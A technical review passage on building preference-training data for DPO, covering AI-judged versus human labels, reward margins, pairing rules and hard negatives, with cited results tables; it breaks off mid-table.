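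Banerjee and colleagues compared synthetic and human-labelled pairs at equal cost. For the synthetic pairs, a model wrote the prompts and both responses, and an AI judge labelled them. For helpfulness, $400 buys about 39,000 synthetic pairs or 307 human-labelled ones. The team trained three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, first with SFT on the chosen responses and then with DPO on the pairs.

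At every matched budget up to 1,000 dollars, pairs labelled by AI judges did at least as well as every human dataset. On helpfulness, the best human dataset overtook them only at 13,000 dollars, and only for two of the three students. On summaries, it never overtook them. Llama-3.1-8B won 72 percent of comparisons with its best judged data and 59 percent with its best human data. Training on a small human dataset could make a student worse. The summary win rate of Qwen-2.5-7B fell from 41 percent before training to 20 percent after training on 230 human pairs, and it took about 6,000 pairs to recover.

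Most of the gain from the judged pairs came within the first few hundred dollars, and Olmo-3-7B's helpfulness win rate dropped from 87.6 to 79.4 percent when the budget reached 1,000 dollars. Mixing the two sources generally gave worse results than using the better one alone.

The datasets differed in their prompts and responses as well as their labels, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the labeller. An LLM graded the results, which could favour data that another LLM had labelled. The grader agreed with the two human annotators about as often as they agreed with each other, but this check covered only 50 comparisons per task. The cost advantage is large enough to hold despite these limitations, but the ranking at large budgets is less certain.

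### When the model judges its own responses

A student can also label its own samples. If it wrote both responses, a bias towards its own work can't favour either one, but the student may still prefer the more predictable text.

Suppose the model being trained words an answer in way A 60 percent of the time and in way B 40 percent of the time, and the two are equally good. In the extreme case where its labelling matches its own word choices, it also picks A in 60 percent of comparisons. At a beta of 1, DPO multiplies the model's odds of A over B by the odds in the labels, from 1.5 to 2.25, which raises A's share to 69 percent. If the updated model labels each new round in the same way, A's share rises to 84 percent after the second round and 96 percent after the third, so the model loses most of its variety in wording without giving better answers.

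Mistakes can grow in the same way, since a student that often makes an error may also miss it when judging. Labels from a separate judge or a verifier break this loop, as long as the judge doesn't share the student's errors.

### Checks before training

The easiest check is to run each comparison in both orders and count how often the winner changes. When it changes, one of the two verdicts must be wrong unless the responses are equally good. So if the winner changes in 20 percent of pairs, labels from a single order are wrong in at least 10 percent of pairs on average. Builders can drop these pairs or collect more verdicts on them. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) also suggests letting the judge answer "Unknown", so that it doesn't have to pick a winner every time.

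An AI judge's verdicts can be consistent and still wrong, so human annotators should relabel a random sample without seeing the judge's choices. For *FinTrace* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026), four finance experts picked the best of three candidate solutions for 100 queries and closely matched the LLM judge, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.89, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If the true agreement rate is 80 percent, the margin of error on the measured rate is about 11 percentage points for a sample of 50 pairs, 8 for 100 and 4.5 for 300.

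Agreement between judge and human understates the judge's accuracy, because people make mistakes too. If their errors are independent, and $A$ is the rate at which they agree, then

$$2A - 1 = (1-2e_{\text{judge}})(1-2e_{\text{human}})$$

If two equally good annotators agree with each other 80 percent of the time and with the judge 74 percent of the time, the formula gives an error rate of about 11 percent for each annotator and 19 percent for the judge. The true error rates are probably higher, because in practice annotators and judges find the same pairs hard. A second LLM is a poor substitute for the human sample. In *TaP* (2025), LLM annotators agreed on more than 90 percent of 300 pairs, while people agreed on nearly 80 percent, and some of the extra agreement may come from shared biases.

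For maths and code, the builder can test the judge against a verifier. They collect pairs with one correct and one incorrect answer, hide the verifier's results from the judge, and count how often the judge picks the correct answer. Some pairs should have a longer wrong answer, to expose any length bias. A judge that fails on these pairs is unlikely to be reliable on open-ended prompts, where no verifier can check its choices.

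## How far apart the two responses should be

After scoring several responses to a prompt, a builder must choose which two to pair. Five responses allow ten pairs, and sixteen allow 120. The choice determines the *reward margin*, the quality gap between the two responses as measured by a reward model or judge. The margin affects how often the label is right and what the model being trained can learn from the pair.

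### Rules for pairing scored responses

Suppose five responses to one prompt have scores of 9, 8, 6, 5 and 2. Six common rules pair them as follows.

| Rule | Pairs | Net push on the responses scored 9, 8, 6, 5 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Best with worst | 1 | +1, 0, 0, 0, −1 |
| Best with a random other | 1 | +1, then −¼ each on average |
| Best with every other | 4 | +4, −1, −1, −1, −1 |
| Neighbours in the ranking | 4 | +1, 0, 0, 0, −1 |
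| All pairs | 10 | +4, +2, 0, −2, −4 |
| All pairs at least 3 points apart | 7 | +3, +2, 0, −1, −4 |

The last column is the number of times a response appears as chosen minus the number of times it appears as rejected. Every pair has the same weight at the start of training, so this difference also shows how strongly, relative to the others, the first update raises or lowers each response's log-probability.

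Neighbour pairs are a poor use of compute. Each middle response is preferred in one pair and rejected in another, so its two effects on the initial update cancel, and the four pairs together give the same update as one best-worst pair. The cancellation weakens later, as the model learns some pairs faster than others.

Using all pairs has a different drawback. The second-best response gets a push half as strong as the best one's, although the builder would rather have the best. Mohsin, Umer and Fox (2026), in *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*, avoided this when they taught models to pick a good strategy for maths problems. A model solved each of 450 problems with eight different strategies, and they paired the best solution with each of the other seven, which gives 7 pairs per problem instead of all 28. In a second stage, which taught models to carry out a chosen strategy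 well, they used a mix of gaps. On a quality scale from 0 to 1, 45 percent of the pairs were at least 0.30 apart, 30 percent were between 0.15 and 0.30, and 25 percent were closer than that. The pipeline raised maths scores by up to 6.6 points, but it also rewrote weak solutions before pairing them, so the gain is weak evidence about the effect of mixing gaps.

### How the gap affects label errors

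A difference between two scores is partly real and partly luck. Say the true quality of the responses to a prompt follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the scorer adds random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The scores then have a variance of 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, and 80 percent of it reflects quality. If two scores differ by $d$, the expected difference in quality is $0.8d$, with an uncertainty of about 0.63. The chance that the lower-scoring response is really the better one is

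$$P(\text{wrong label}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{0.8\,d}{0.63}\right) \approx \Phi(-1.26\,d)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. For any noise level $s$ and any share $\rho$ of the score variance that reflects quality, the formula is $\Phi\left(-\frac{d}{s}\sqrt{\rho/2}\right)$.

The table shows the error rates for the average gaps between the best score and the others when there are five samples. The last column gives the result of the $1-2e$ rule from the previous section.

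| Best response paired with | Average gap in score | Chance of a wrong label at that gap | Signal left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 0.75 | 17% | 66% |
| Third | 1.30 | 5% | 90% |
| Fourth | 1.85 | 1% | 98% |
| Worst | 2.60 | 0.05% | 99.9% |

For some prompts, the responses' scores are closer together than average. Over all prompts, the preference label is wrong about 23 percent of the time when the best response is paired with the second best, and about 1 percent of the time when it is paired with the worst. Pairing the best response with a random other one gives an error rate in between.

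The same ordering appeared when training image generators. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization*, generated four images per prompt and ran DPO on the pair with the largest reward margin, on all six pairs, or on the pair with the smallest margin. Training on the largest margins was fastest and ended with the best results, and training on the smallest did worst. In the paper's example, four images score 0.9, 0.1, 0.07 and 0.05. The first clearly beats the rest, but the other three of the six pairs compare images whose scores are too close to mean much.

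### Early tests of the rules on text

Khaki, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RS-DPO*, compared several rules for choosing pairs, using a Llama-2-7B model after SFT. They sampled 16 responses per prompt, scored them with a reward model, and ran DPO on the pairs each rule selected. Their minimum-gap rule kept every pair for which $\sigma(\text{gap})$ exceeded a threshold of 0.90, 0.85 or 0.80, equivalent to reward gaps of 2.20, 1.73 and 1.39.

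The table gives two scores for each dataset. For MT-Bench, GPT-4 grades answers to 80 two-turn questions from 1 to 10. The AlpacaEval score is a win rate from the older version, which uses a weaker baseline model and doesn't correct for response length.

| Rule | Anthropic dialogues: pairs | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval | WebGPT questions: pairs | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | | 5.12 | 60.2 | | 5.12 | 60.2 |
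| Best with worst | 10,300 | 5.34 | 72.5 | 12,193 | 5.24 | 69.2 |
| Best with random | 10,300 | 5.07 | 70.0 | 12,193 | 5.04 | 69.9 |
| Gap above 2.20 | 12,795 | 5.44 | 73.8 | 3,449 | 5.13 | 68.9 |
| Gap above 1.73 | 32,640 | 5.49 | 74.2 | 11,458 | 5.24 | 72.3 |
| Gap above 1.39 | 63,938 | 5.36 | 79.7 | 29,698 | 5.31 | 72.9 |

Best-worst pairs gave better results than best-random pairs on MT-Bench with both datasets. On AlpacaEval the two rules were within about one standard error (2.6 points) of each other. Khaki and colleagues attribute the weaker results of best-random pairs to cases in which the random response happened to be good, which makes the pair noisy.

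The results for thresholds are harder to interpret. Loosening the cut-off raised AlpacaEval scores in both halves of the table. But when a stronger reward model scored the WebGPT responses, loosening the cut-off from 1.73 to 1.39 doubled the number of pairs and lowered the AlpacaEval score from 74.9 to 67.6. Even the loosest cut-off kept only 5 percent of the 1.24 million possible pairs from 10,300 prompts with 16 responses each.

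### Training on the widest gaps first

Narrow pairs can also be saved for late in training. Pattnaik and colleagues did this in 2024 with Curri-DPO, which applies *curriculum learning* (training on easy examples before hard ones) to DPO. As *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes it, a judge or a person ranks four responses to each prompt, and the builder pairs the best response with each of the other three. Training starts with the pair containing the worst response, then moves to the third-best and finally the second-best. After each stage, the current model becomes the new reference model, so each new pair starts with its full weight.

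The method delays the noisiest labels but doesn't make them more accurate. In the five-sample example, about one in four pairs in the last stage would still be labeled incorrectly.

*Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) extended the idea and tested it on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. It reports significant improvements over ordinary baselines, with the best results when the order depended on the model's own progress instead of a fixed schedule. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) instead proposes training on narrow pairs with an SFT loss. This avoids much of the labelling problem when both responses are good, because either one is worth imitating.

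### What happens with hundreds of samples

Preference pairs are usually made from the best and worst of five sampled responses. Sampling more responses doesn't always produce better pairs. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) sampled up to 400 responses per UltraFeedback prompt and scored them with ArmoRM, an open reward model. DPO on the best-worst pairs raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-controlled AlpacaEval score from 23.8 to 45.2 with 5 samples per prompt and 46.9 with 20, but only to 43.0 with 60 and 42.0 with 400.

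To find out which part of the pair caused the problem, they selected responses by position in the score distribution. For each prompt they computed the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of 200 scores. They then took the responses closest to $\mu-2\sigma$, $\mu-\sigma$, $\mu$, $\mu+\sigma$ and $\mu+2\sigma$, along with the highest and lowest. Seven positions give 21 pairs, so they trained 21 versions of each of four models, one for each pair.

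The pair at $\mu+2\sigma$ over $\mu-2\sigma$ did best in most cases and gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct a score of 48.18. Pairing the best response with the worst scored about 3 points lower with five samples and 5 points lower with the same 200 samples (43.11). A narrower pair, $\mu+2\sigma$ over $\mu+\sigma$, scored 34.63. A smaller grid with 400 samples per prompt shows the pattern more fully.

| Position of the rejected response | Chosen: highest score | Chosen: $\mu+2\sigma$ |
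|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 42.0 | 39.4 |
| $\mu-2\sigma$ | 49.1 | 50.7 |
| $\mu-\sigma$ | 48.3 | 48.4 |
| $\mu$ | 48.2 | 46.8 |
| $\mu+\sigma$ | 42.3 | 35.2 |
| $\mu+2\sigma$ | 28.4 | |

The table supports a looser conclusion than Xiao and colleagues' claim that $\mu-2\sigma$ is the key position for the rejected response. When the chosen response has the highest score, rejected responses anywhere from $\mu-2\sigma$ to the average give AlpacaEval results within a point of each other, and the sampling error on its 805 prompts is nearly two points. Results fall clearly only when the rejected response is the very worst or better than average.

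They also tried $\mu-3\sigma$ and $\mu-4\sigma$ and found results close to those for the lowest score. That test adds little, because the lowest of 200 draws from a normal distribution is typically only 2.75 standard deviations below the mean, so the response closest to $\mu-4\sigma$ is usually the lowest one.

Xiao and colleagues' practical recipe is simpler than the grid. It uses the highest-scoring of all the samples as the chosen response and the lowest-scoring of five random ones as the rejected response. They describe the worst of five as an approximation of $\mu-2\sigma$, although on average it lies only 1.16 standard deviations below the mean. The recipe still works, as expected from the small differences between scores in the middle of the table. Scores rose as the number of samples increased from 5 to 200 for three of the four models, but for Llama-3-8B-Instruct they dipped slightly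 between 100 and 200.

The benefit over a well-tuned five-sample run may be small. An earlier project reported 48.2 for DPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with best-worst pairs from five samples, 3 points above Xiao and colleagues' own version of that baseline. Xiao and colleagues' run that paired the highest-scoring response with one scoring $\mu-2\sigma$ used 80 times as many samples and finished less than a point above 48.2.

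### Why the extremes fail

Random scorer noise can't explain the decline. Increasing the number of samples in the example from five to 200 widens the average gap between the best and worst responses from 2.6 to about 6.1 and nearly eliminates the chance of a wrong label.

Rare, large scoring mistakes are more likely to affect the pair when the pool is larger. Suppose a reward model badly misjudges one response in 100. A pool of five contains such a response 5 percent of the time, and a pool of 200 contains one 87 percent of the time. If the mistake is large enough, that response gets the highest or lowest score in its pool, so a best-worst rule selects it. This is *scorer exploitation*, in which selecting for extreme scores picks out the scorer's errors instead of very good or very bad responses. *Less is More* (2025) gives some evidence that this happens. It reports that pairs with the largest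 margin under one strong reward model could be ambiguous under another that performed similarly on a standard benchmark.

The grid suggests that most of the damage comes from the rejected side. Replacing the lowest-scoring rejected response with one at $\mu-2\sigma$ added at least 7 points, while replacing the highest-scoring chosen response with one at $\mu+2\sigma$ added at most 1.6. The student writes a response as bad as the worst of 400 only about once in 400 tries, so lowering the probability of that response barely changes the student's output. Responses nearer the middle of the distribution are much more common.

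Easy pairs also stop contributing much to training sooner. The model can quickly build up a large DPO margin on a pair whose rejected response has an obvious flaw, such as breaking off halfway or answering in the wrong language. At a margin of 4, a pair's weight has fallen from 0.50 to 0.018. A harder pair still at a margin of 0.5 has a weight of 0.38, which is 21 times as large. If every pair is easy, the updates become small before the model has learned to choose between plausible answers.

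Xiao and colleagues recorded the training loss for six of their datasets, and the losses fit this account. Training on the highest-over-lowest pairs gave the lowest loss, but the resulting model did worse than models trained on less extreme pairs. With the highest-over-$\mu+2\sigma$ pairs, the loss hardly fell, which suggests that the model couldn't tell the two responses apart.

Their theoretical explanation is less convincing. They substitute the approximate best-worst gap, $2\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ for $n$ samples, into the DPO loss and show that the loss flattens out as $n$ grows. But the DPO loss doesn't contain the reward gap. The signal fades because the student learns the pair quickly, which a large reward gap makes more likely but doesn't guarantee.

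No experiment has separated these causes. A builder could read a few dozen of the lowest-scoring responses to see whether the low scores come from scoring mistakes, rare breakdowns or ordinary bad answers.

### Gaps the student hasn't learned yet

A reward margin shows how differently the scorer rates two responses. It doesn't show whether the student already prefers the right one. Earlier work on selecting pairs had therefore split in two directions. Some researchers kept the pairs with the largest reward margins, and others kept those with the smallest margin in the model's own probabilities. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, point out that the two rules can give opposite verdicts on the same pair, and they combine them:

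$$M_{AP} = |r(y_w)-r(y_l)| \;-\; |\hat r_\theta(y_w)-\hat r_\theta(y_l)|$$

$r$ is the reward model's score and $\hat r_\theta$ is the score implied by the student's probabilities. The metric is high when the reward model scores the two responses far apart and the student doesn't yet. It is zero when both models put the same gap between the responses, so the student has little left to learn from the pair.

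The student's DPO margin is zero for every pair before training, so Huang and colleagues instead use beta times the average log-probability per token, as in SimPO, a DPO variant with no reference model. Beta then controls the balance between the two terms. When beta is near zero, the metric ranks pairs by reward margin alone, and when beta is very large, it ranks them by how close the two responses are for the student.

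In their first test, Huang and colleagues kept the top 40 percent of two datasets, about 24,000 pairs each. Compared with training on a random 40 percent, this raised the AlpacaEval score of one student, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, by 2.5 points and that of the other, Gemma-2-9B-it, by 6.2. It also beat each of the two simpler rules. Most of these runs used SimPO. Their second test compared SimPO and DPO directly. Each student trained on 10,000 pairs from UltraFeedback prompts and then on 20,000, with the second 10,000 coming from different sources. The table gives AlpacaEval scores.

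| Second 10,000 pairs | Llama, DPO | Gemma, DPO | Llama, SimPO | Gemma, SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8 | 54.0 | 28.5 | 56.9 |
| More UltraFeedback prompts, no selection | 42.7 | 62.6 | 35.8 | 66.4 |
| Rewritten prompts, largest reward margin | 40.0 | 63.3 | 41.1 | 66.8 |
| Rewritten prompts, highest $M_{AP}$ | 42.8 | 63.9 | 43.8 | 66.9 |

For DPO, the selected pairs beat unselected ones by only 0.1 and 1.3 points. The only large gain, 8 points, is with SimPO on Llama. Subtracting the student's own margin looks better than using the reward margin alone, since the last row beats the one above it in every column, but the small DPO gains are a weak reason to build a selection step.

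The absolute values in the formula guard against scoring mistakes. In one pair from their data, the reward model rated a wrong answer 6.2 points above the right one, while the student's probabilities favoured the right one by 5.5. Without absolute values the pair would score 11.7, almost seven times the average, and be selected for training. With them it scores 0.7, below the average of about 1.3. However, the absolute values also exclude pairs where the reward model is right and the student is confidently wrong, which are the mistakes most worth correcting. Huang and colleagues report that GPT-4 agreed more often with the labels of pairs selected this way, so the benefit seems to have outweighed this drawback in their data.

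### Raising the minimum margin

In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) varied the minimum margin between the two responses in Direct Nash Optimization, a method that repeats sampling, scoring and DPO over several rounds. DPO treats every label as certain, so a response that would win 60 percent of comparisons counts the same as one that would win 95 percent. Direct Nash Optimization keeps only large-margin pairs partly because their labels are nearly certain.

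In each of three rounds, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote several responses per prompt, and GPT-4o rated them from 0 to 6 along with its own response. A response rated at least 5 could be the chosen one, and any response rated far enough below it could be the rejected one. The results are length-controlled win rates against GPT-4o's answers, and the model started at 31.7%.

| Minimum margin | Win rate | Pairs | Average rating of rejected responses |
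|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.6 | 148,764 | 3.70 |
| 2 | 37.7 | 55,402 | 3.39 |
| 3 | 39.0 | 24,926 | 2.01 |
| 4 | 37.4 | 13,575 | 1.42 |
| 5 | 38.1 | 1,815 | 0.92 |

The results span 2.4 points, and the standard error of a single evaluation is nearly 2. Each row is one training run, so the peak at a margin of 3 may well be noise. The flat result is still informative because the number of pairs fell by a factor of 82. With batches of 32, one pass through the 1,815 pairs at the largest margin takes about 57 training steps, yet they worked as well as a dataset that takes thousands.

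A higher margin makes the labels more reliable but leaves fewer pairs to learn from, and these two effects may cancel. The share of pairs in which GPT-4o's response was chosen also rose, from about 30 percent to between 35 and 38 percent, so Tsai and colleagues warn against reading the sweep as a test of the margin alone. The average rating of the chosen responses stayed between 5.8 and 6.0, so the sweep mostly made the rejected ones worse. Pan and colleagues had likewise found that making the rejected responses worse matters little when the chosen responses stay the same.

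### Setting a threshold

There is good evidence for keeping some minimum gap in quality between the two responses. Pairs with narrow gaps did worst in Xiao and colleagues' grid and in the image experiment, and the label arithmetic explains why. Above that minimum, widening the gap mostly made little difference. Tsai and colleagues' win rates hardly changed, Khaki and colleagues' best cut-off varied with the dataset and reward model, and Geng and colleagues' gains stopped at a gap of 0.55 on their five-point scale.

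These numbers don't carry over to a different scorer, because the scales differ. The ratio of the gap to the scorer's noise is more portable. In the five-sample example, an error rate of 5 percent requires a gap of 1.3, which is 2.6 times the noise. A builder can estimate the noise by scoring a few hundred responses with a second scorer on the same scale. If the two scorers' errors are independent and equally large, the noise of each is the standard deviation of the differences between their scores, divided by $\sqrt2$. This estimate misses biases that the scorers share, such as a preference for longer responses.

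A threshold is still useful with the best-worst rule. On an easy prompt, all five responses may be almost equally good. If their quality has a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 1 and the scorer's noise is still 0.5, the average best-worst gap is 1.19, and nearly all of it comes from noise. The label is wrong 37 percent of the time. A threshold of 1.3 would remove most of these pairs. Positions such as $\mu\pm2\sigma$ have the same weakness as the best-worst rule, since they depend on each prompt's spread, however small it is.

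A stricter threshold would also remove some prompts entirely, so the dataset would lean towards prompts on which the student is inconsistent. That is often useful, but a builder who tightens the threshold should check which topics disappear.

### When a good selector builds poor pairs

A score that picks good responses can still be a poor basis for pairs, because the lowest-scoring response must also be bad in a way the student should unlearn. In Xiao and colleagues' experiments, the average reward of the top-scoring responses kept rising with more samples, while the best-worst pairs from the same reward model got worse.

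Training can also leave little difference between responses for a score to measure. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) studied tasks in which a response must meet two conditions, such as solving a GSM8K problem correctly and putting the final answer in the required box. A separate scorer checked the format. DPO raised the share of the model's responses with the right format from 42 to 98 percent.

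They measured the format scorer by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random successful response above a random failed one, where 0.5 is guesswork. It fell from 0.92 to 0.51 over the course of training, although the scorer had hardly changed in its ability to spot a missing box. The reason is the mix of failures:

$$\text{AUC} = (1-q)\,A_{\text{own}} + q\,A_{\text{cross}}$$

Here $q$ is the share of failed responses that already have the right format. $A_{\text{own}}$ is how well the scorer separates successes from badly formatted failures, and $A_{\text{cross}}$ is how well it separates them from well-formatted failures. A format scorer can do the first but not the second, so $A_{\text{cross}}$ is close to 0.5. Before training, $q$ was 0.16, and the formula gives 0.84 × 0.997 + 0.16 × 0.507 = 0.92. After training, $q$ was 0.96, so nearly all the weight was on $A_{\text{cross}}$.

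Cieślak and Łubiński mainly discuss how to evaluate and retrain scorers, but the arithmetic also applies to pairs. Suppose the trained model gets the format right 98 percent of the time, and a builder samples 16 responses per prompt and pairs the best and worst by format score. On 72 percent of prompts, all 16 have the right format, so small fluctuations in the score decide which response is labeled as chosen. On the other 28 percent, the pair trains the model on formatting it already almost always gets right. The builder can still use the scorer to discard badly formatted responses before pairing, then check the final answers to decide which response is chosen.

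## Choosing or writing the rejected response

Half of every DPO update comes from the rejected response, and the lowest-scoring answer in a pool is often a poor choice for it. Many dataset builders instead look for a *hard negative*, a rejected response that is difficult to tell from a good one. People use the term in at least three senses, and a response can be hard in one sense and easy in another.

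### Three meanings of "hard"

In an invented example, the prompt is "A shirt costs £40 after a 20 percent discount. What did it cost before?" The chosen response is "£40 is 80% of the original price, so the original price was 40 ÷ 0.8 = £50."

| Meaning | Measured by | A rejected response that is hard in this sense |
|---|---|---|
| Close in score | Difference between the two scores from a reward model or judge | "£50." |
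| Close in wording | Shared words, or the number of edits between the texts | "£40 is 80% of the original price, so the original price was 40 ÷ 0.8 = £55." |
| Likely under the model | Reference likelihood, the response's average log-probability per token under the reference model | "20% of £40 is £8, so the original price was £48." |

The bare "£50." is correct, and a judge might score it only slightly below the full answer, though the two share little text. The £55 answer differs from the chosen one by one number, but a competent student would almost never write it. The £48 answer is a common mistake, so the student gives it a high probability even though a verifier rejects it.

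Pairs with close scores are more likely to be mislabeled. If the wording is close, the updates from the chosen and rejected responses nearly cancel. If the student assigns a high probability to the rejected response, much of that response may be text the student also needs for its correct answers.

### Four ways to get one

| Source | Method | Invented example for the shirt prompt |
|---|---|---|
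| The student's own verified errors | Sample several answers and keep one that the verifier marks wrong | "80% is £40, so 100% must be £45." |
| The student's low-temperature errors | Do the same at a low sampling temperature | "20% of £40 is £8, so the original price was £48." |
| An older or smaller model | Give it the same prompt and keep a wrong answer | "The discount was 20, so 40 + 20 = £60." |
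| A corrupted copy of the chosen response | Change one step and leave the rest alone | "£40 is 20% of the original price, so the original price was 40 ÷ 0.2 = £200." |

At a temperature of 0.5, a model squares its token probabilities and rescales them to sum to one. If the student assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 to the answers 48, 50 and 46, they become 0.60, 0.38 and 0.02. The common mistake, 48, then makes up 96 percent of the wrong answers, up from 83 percent.

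In *From Oracle to Noisy Context*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) used a speech recognition model's own errors as rejected responses. The model transcribes a talk one utterance at a time, with its transcripts of earlier utterances as context, so one mistake can cause another. They ran it on its training set, kept the cases in which more than 20 percent of the words were wrong, and paired each of the model's transcripts with the true one. With two earlier utterances as context, DPO lowered the word error rate on TED talks from 5.47 to 5.17 percent. More SFT on the same cases raised it to 6.10 percent, so the contrast between right and wrong transcripts helped the model in a way that imitating the right ones didn't.

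DPO lowered the error rate in five of the six set-ups that used one to three earlier utterances. But at full strength the trained weights changed the output too much and sometimes made the text less coherent, so Guo and colleagues scaled them to a quarter strength at inference. They didn't try rejected transcripts from any other model.

Making the rejected response by corrupting a copy of the chosen one needs no verifier, because the builder knows what is wrong with the copy. The edit has to damage the part that the answer depends on. *PEA-DPO* (2026) trained models that read images, and made each rejected example by damaging the chosen image. Removing the content that the question depended on worked better than masking random blocks, rotating the image, cropping it or turning it black. The equivalent for text is to change the step that decides an argument's conclusion. Deleting random words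 teaches the student to avoid garbled text, which it already rarely writes.

*Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026) tested the value of near-identical wording in a related task. It trained embedding models, which turn texts into vectors, to place opinions with the same stance close together. Hard negatives reversed the original's stance but kept most of its words, with a word overlap of 0.70, compared with 0.12 for easy negatives. Training with hard negatives alone reached 78.9 percent on the difficult test cases. Adding hard positives, which keep the stance and change the words, raised this only to 79.9. On natural text, the combination scored 1.7 points higher than hard negatives alone, so the positives, which correspond to chosen responses, mattered too.

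A builder with many scored candidates can also pick a rejected response similar to the chosen one without making the label unreliable. *Beyond the Vacuum* (2026) trained a model to select combinations of writing strategies that make a document more visible in AI search results. To pick each rejected combination, it kept only those that were reliably worse than the chosen one in a statistical test, then took the one that differed from it in the fewest strategies. For text responses, the same rule would mean setting a minimum reward margin and picking the most similar response that scores lower by at least that margin.

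### The argument from search engines

Much of the enthusiasm for hard negatives comes from search. Developers train a *retriever*, a model that quickly finds candidate passages for a query, to score the right passage above wrong ones. Random wrong passages are usually about something else, so the retriever soon stops learning from them. It learns more from hard negatives, which are on the right topic but don't answer the query.

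Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization*, apply this to preference training. In their analogy the language model is the retriever, because it searches the space of possible responses for a probable one, and the reward model is the reranker. They order rejected responses by difficulty:

1. **Easiest:** a random response that has nothing to do with the prompt.
2. **Easy:** a response to a related but different prompt.
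3. **Hard:** a wrong answer to the prompt, sampled at a high temperature.
4. **Hardest:** a wrong answer to the prompt, sampled at a low temperature.

Jin and colleagues trained Mathstral-7B, a maths model, on GSM8K with repeated rounds of DPO, using a correct answer as the chosen response. The harder the rejected responses, the better the final model. In a test on general conversation with another model, however, lowering the sampling temperature helped at first but then made results worse. They attribute this to a loss of variety, since a model sampled at a very low temperature writes nearly the same answer every time.

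Jin and colleagues acknowledge a difference between the two fields that weakens the analogy. A retriever can't compare the right passage with millions of others at each training step, so it trains on a small sample, and hard negatives make that sample more useful. A language model in SFT already compares the right token with its whole vocabulary at every step, so when preference training starts, it has far less left to learn from ordinary negatives than a retriever has.

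The ladder also leaves out another model's wrong answers to the same prompt, an important source of rejected responses. Its top two steps both use the student's own mistakes, so the experiment doesn't show whether another model's would have worked better.

### Sampling rejected responses by score

Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *HPS*, define hardness as closeness in score. Their method, Hard Preference Sampling, takes the best response to a prompt as the chosen one and draws the rejected one at random from the rest, with probabilities that depend on the reward scores $r$:

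$$q(y_i)=\frac{e^{\gamma\, r(y_i)}}{\sum_j e^{\gamma\, r(y_j)}}$$

The sum runs over all the rejected candidates, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly the method favors high-scoring ones. Suppose three rejected candidates have scores of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1.

| $\gamma$ | Probability of picking 0.8 | Of picking 0.5 | Of picking 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 3% | 12% | 86% |
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 5 | 80% | 18% | 2% |

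Zou and colleagues raised $\gamma$ from −5 to 5 in steps, so training began with the worst responses and ended with the nearly good ones. Because each prompt contributes only one rejected response at a time, training took 64 GPU hours, compared with 63 for ordinary DPO and 168 for a loss that uses the full ranking.

The table compares their method with DPO on the best and worst responses to each prompt. The student was an 8B Llama model after SFT, and each prompt had about 100 responses. The datasets were Anthropic's dialogues and a set of safety-related questions.

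| Measure | DPO, best over worst | Hard Preference Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-model score, dialogues | 0.431 | 0.430 |
| Reward-model score, safety | 0.417 | 0.407 |
| DPO margin without beta, dialogues | 0.35 | 2.72 |
| DPO margin without beta, safety | −5.44 | −5.36 |
| Human rating, 1 to 5 | 3.82 | 3.93 |
| Head-to-head wins by LLM judge, dialogues | 13.6% | 58.7% |
| Head-to-head wins by LLM judge, safety | 11.2% | 56.1% |

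The remaining head-to-head comparisons were ties. Zou and colleagues emphasise the larger margin and take it to mean that the model writes fewer harmful responses. A larger margin alone doesn't show that, because likelihood displacement can produce one too, and they didn't measure how often the trained model wrote harmful responses.

The judge's verdicts clearly favour the method, but the reward model scores the two students almost equally, and the human ratings come from only 30 prompts. The baseline, which rejects the worst of 100 responses, may also have been weak, since Xiao and colleagues found that best-worst pairs from hundreds of samples did worse than pairs from five. The results are stronger evidence for avoiding extreme rejected responses than for choosing the closest ones.

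When a loss uses several rejected responses at once, easy ones can also weaken the effect of useful ones. In a recommender system, *DynamicPO* (2026) found that the score for one such loss peaked at 0.692 with five rejected responses per example and fell to 0.665 with 19. It suggests that the many rejected responses the model already separates well dilute the effect of the few near the decision boundary.

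### Errors from smaller models

*Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a student's own likely mistakes make the best rejected responses. If they do, replacing them with a weaker model's mistakes should hurt performance. The students were Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters.

Each student first went through SFT on 75,752 programming problems with answers by GPT-4o that had passed their unit tests. DPO followed on 24,248 other problems. The chosen response was always a correct GPT-4o answer, and the rejected one always failed at least one test. For a given student, only the author of the rejected response changed. It was one of three kinds:

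- a smaller Qwen model, left untrained ("frozen");
- the student's original version, from before SFT;
- the student after SFT, which is also the reference model for DPO.

The table gives code accuracy, the average share of passing answers when the model answers each of 5,000 new problems four times.

| Student | After SFT | More SFT on the chosen responses | DPO, best smaller model's errors | DPO, original student's errors | DPO, SFT student's errors |
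|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 55.6 | 56.3 | 58.5 (0.5B) | 54.6 | 52.7 |
| 14B | 60.2 | 60.9 | 62.6 (3B) | 59.6 | 58.2 |
| 32B | 62.9 | 64.5 | 65.5 (7B) | 63.9 | 63.1 |
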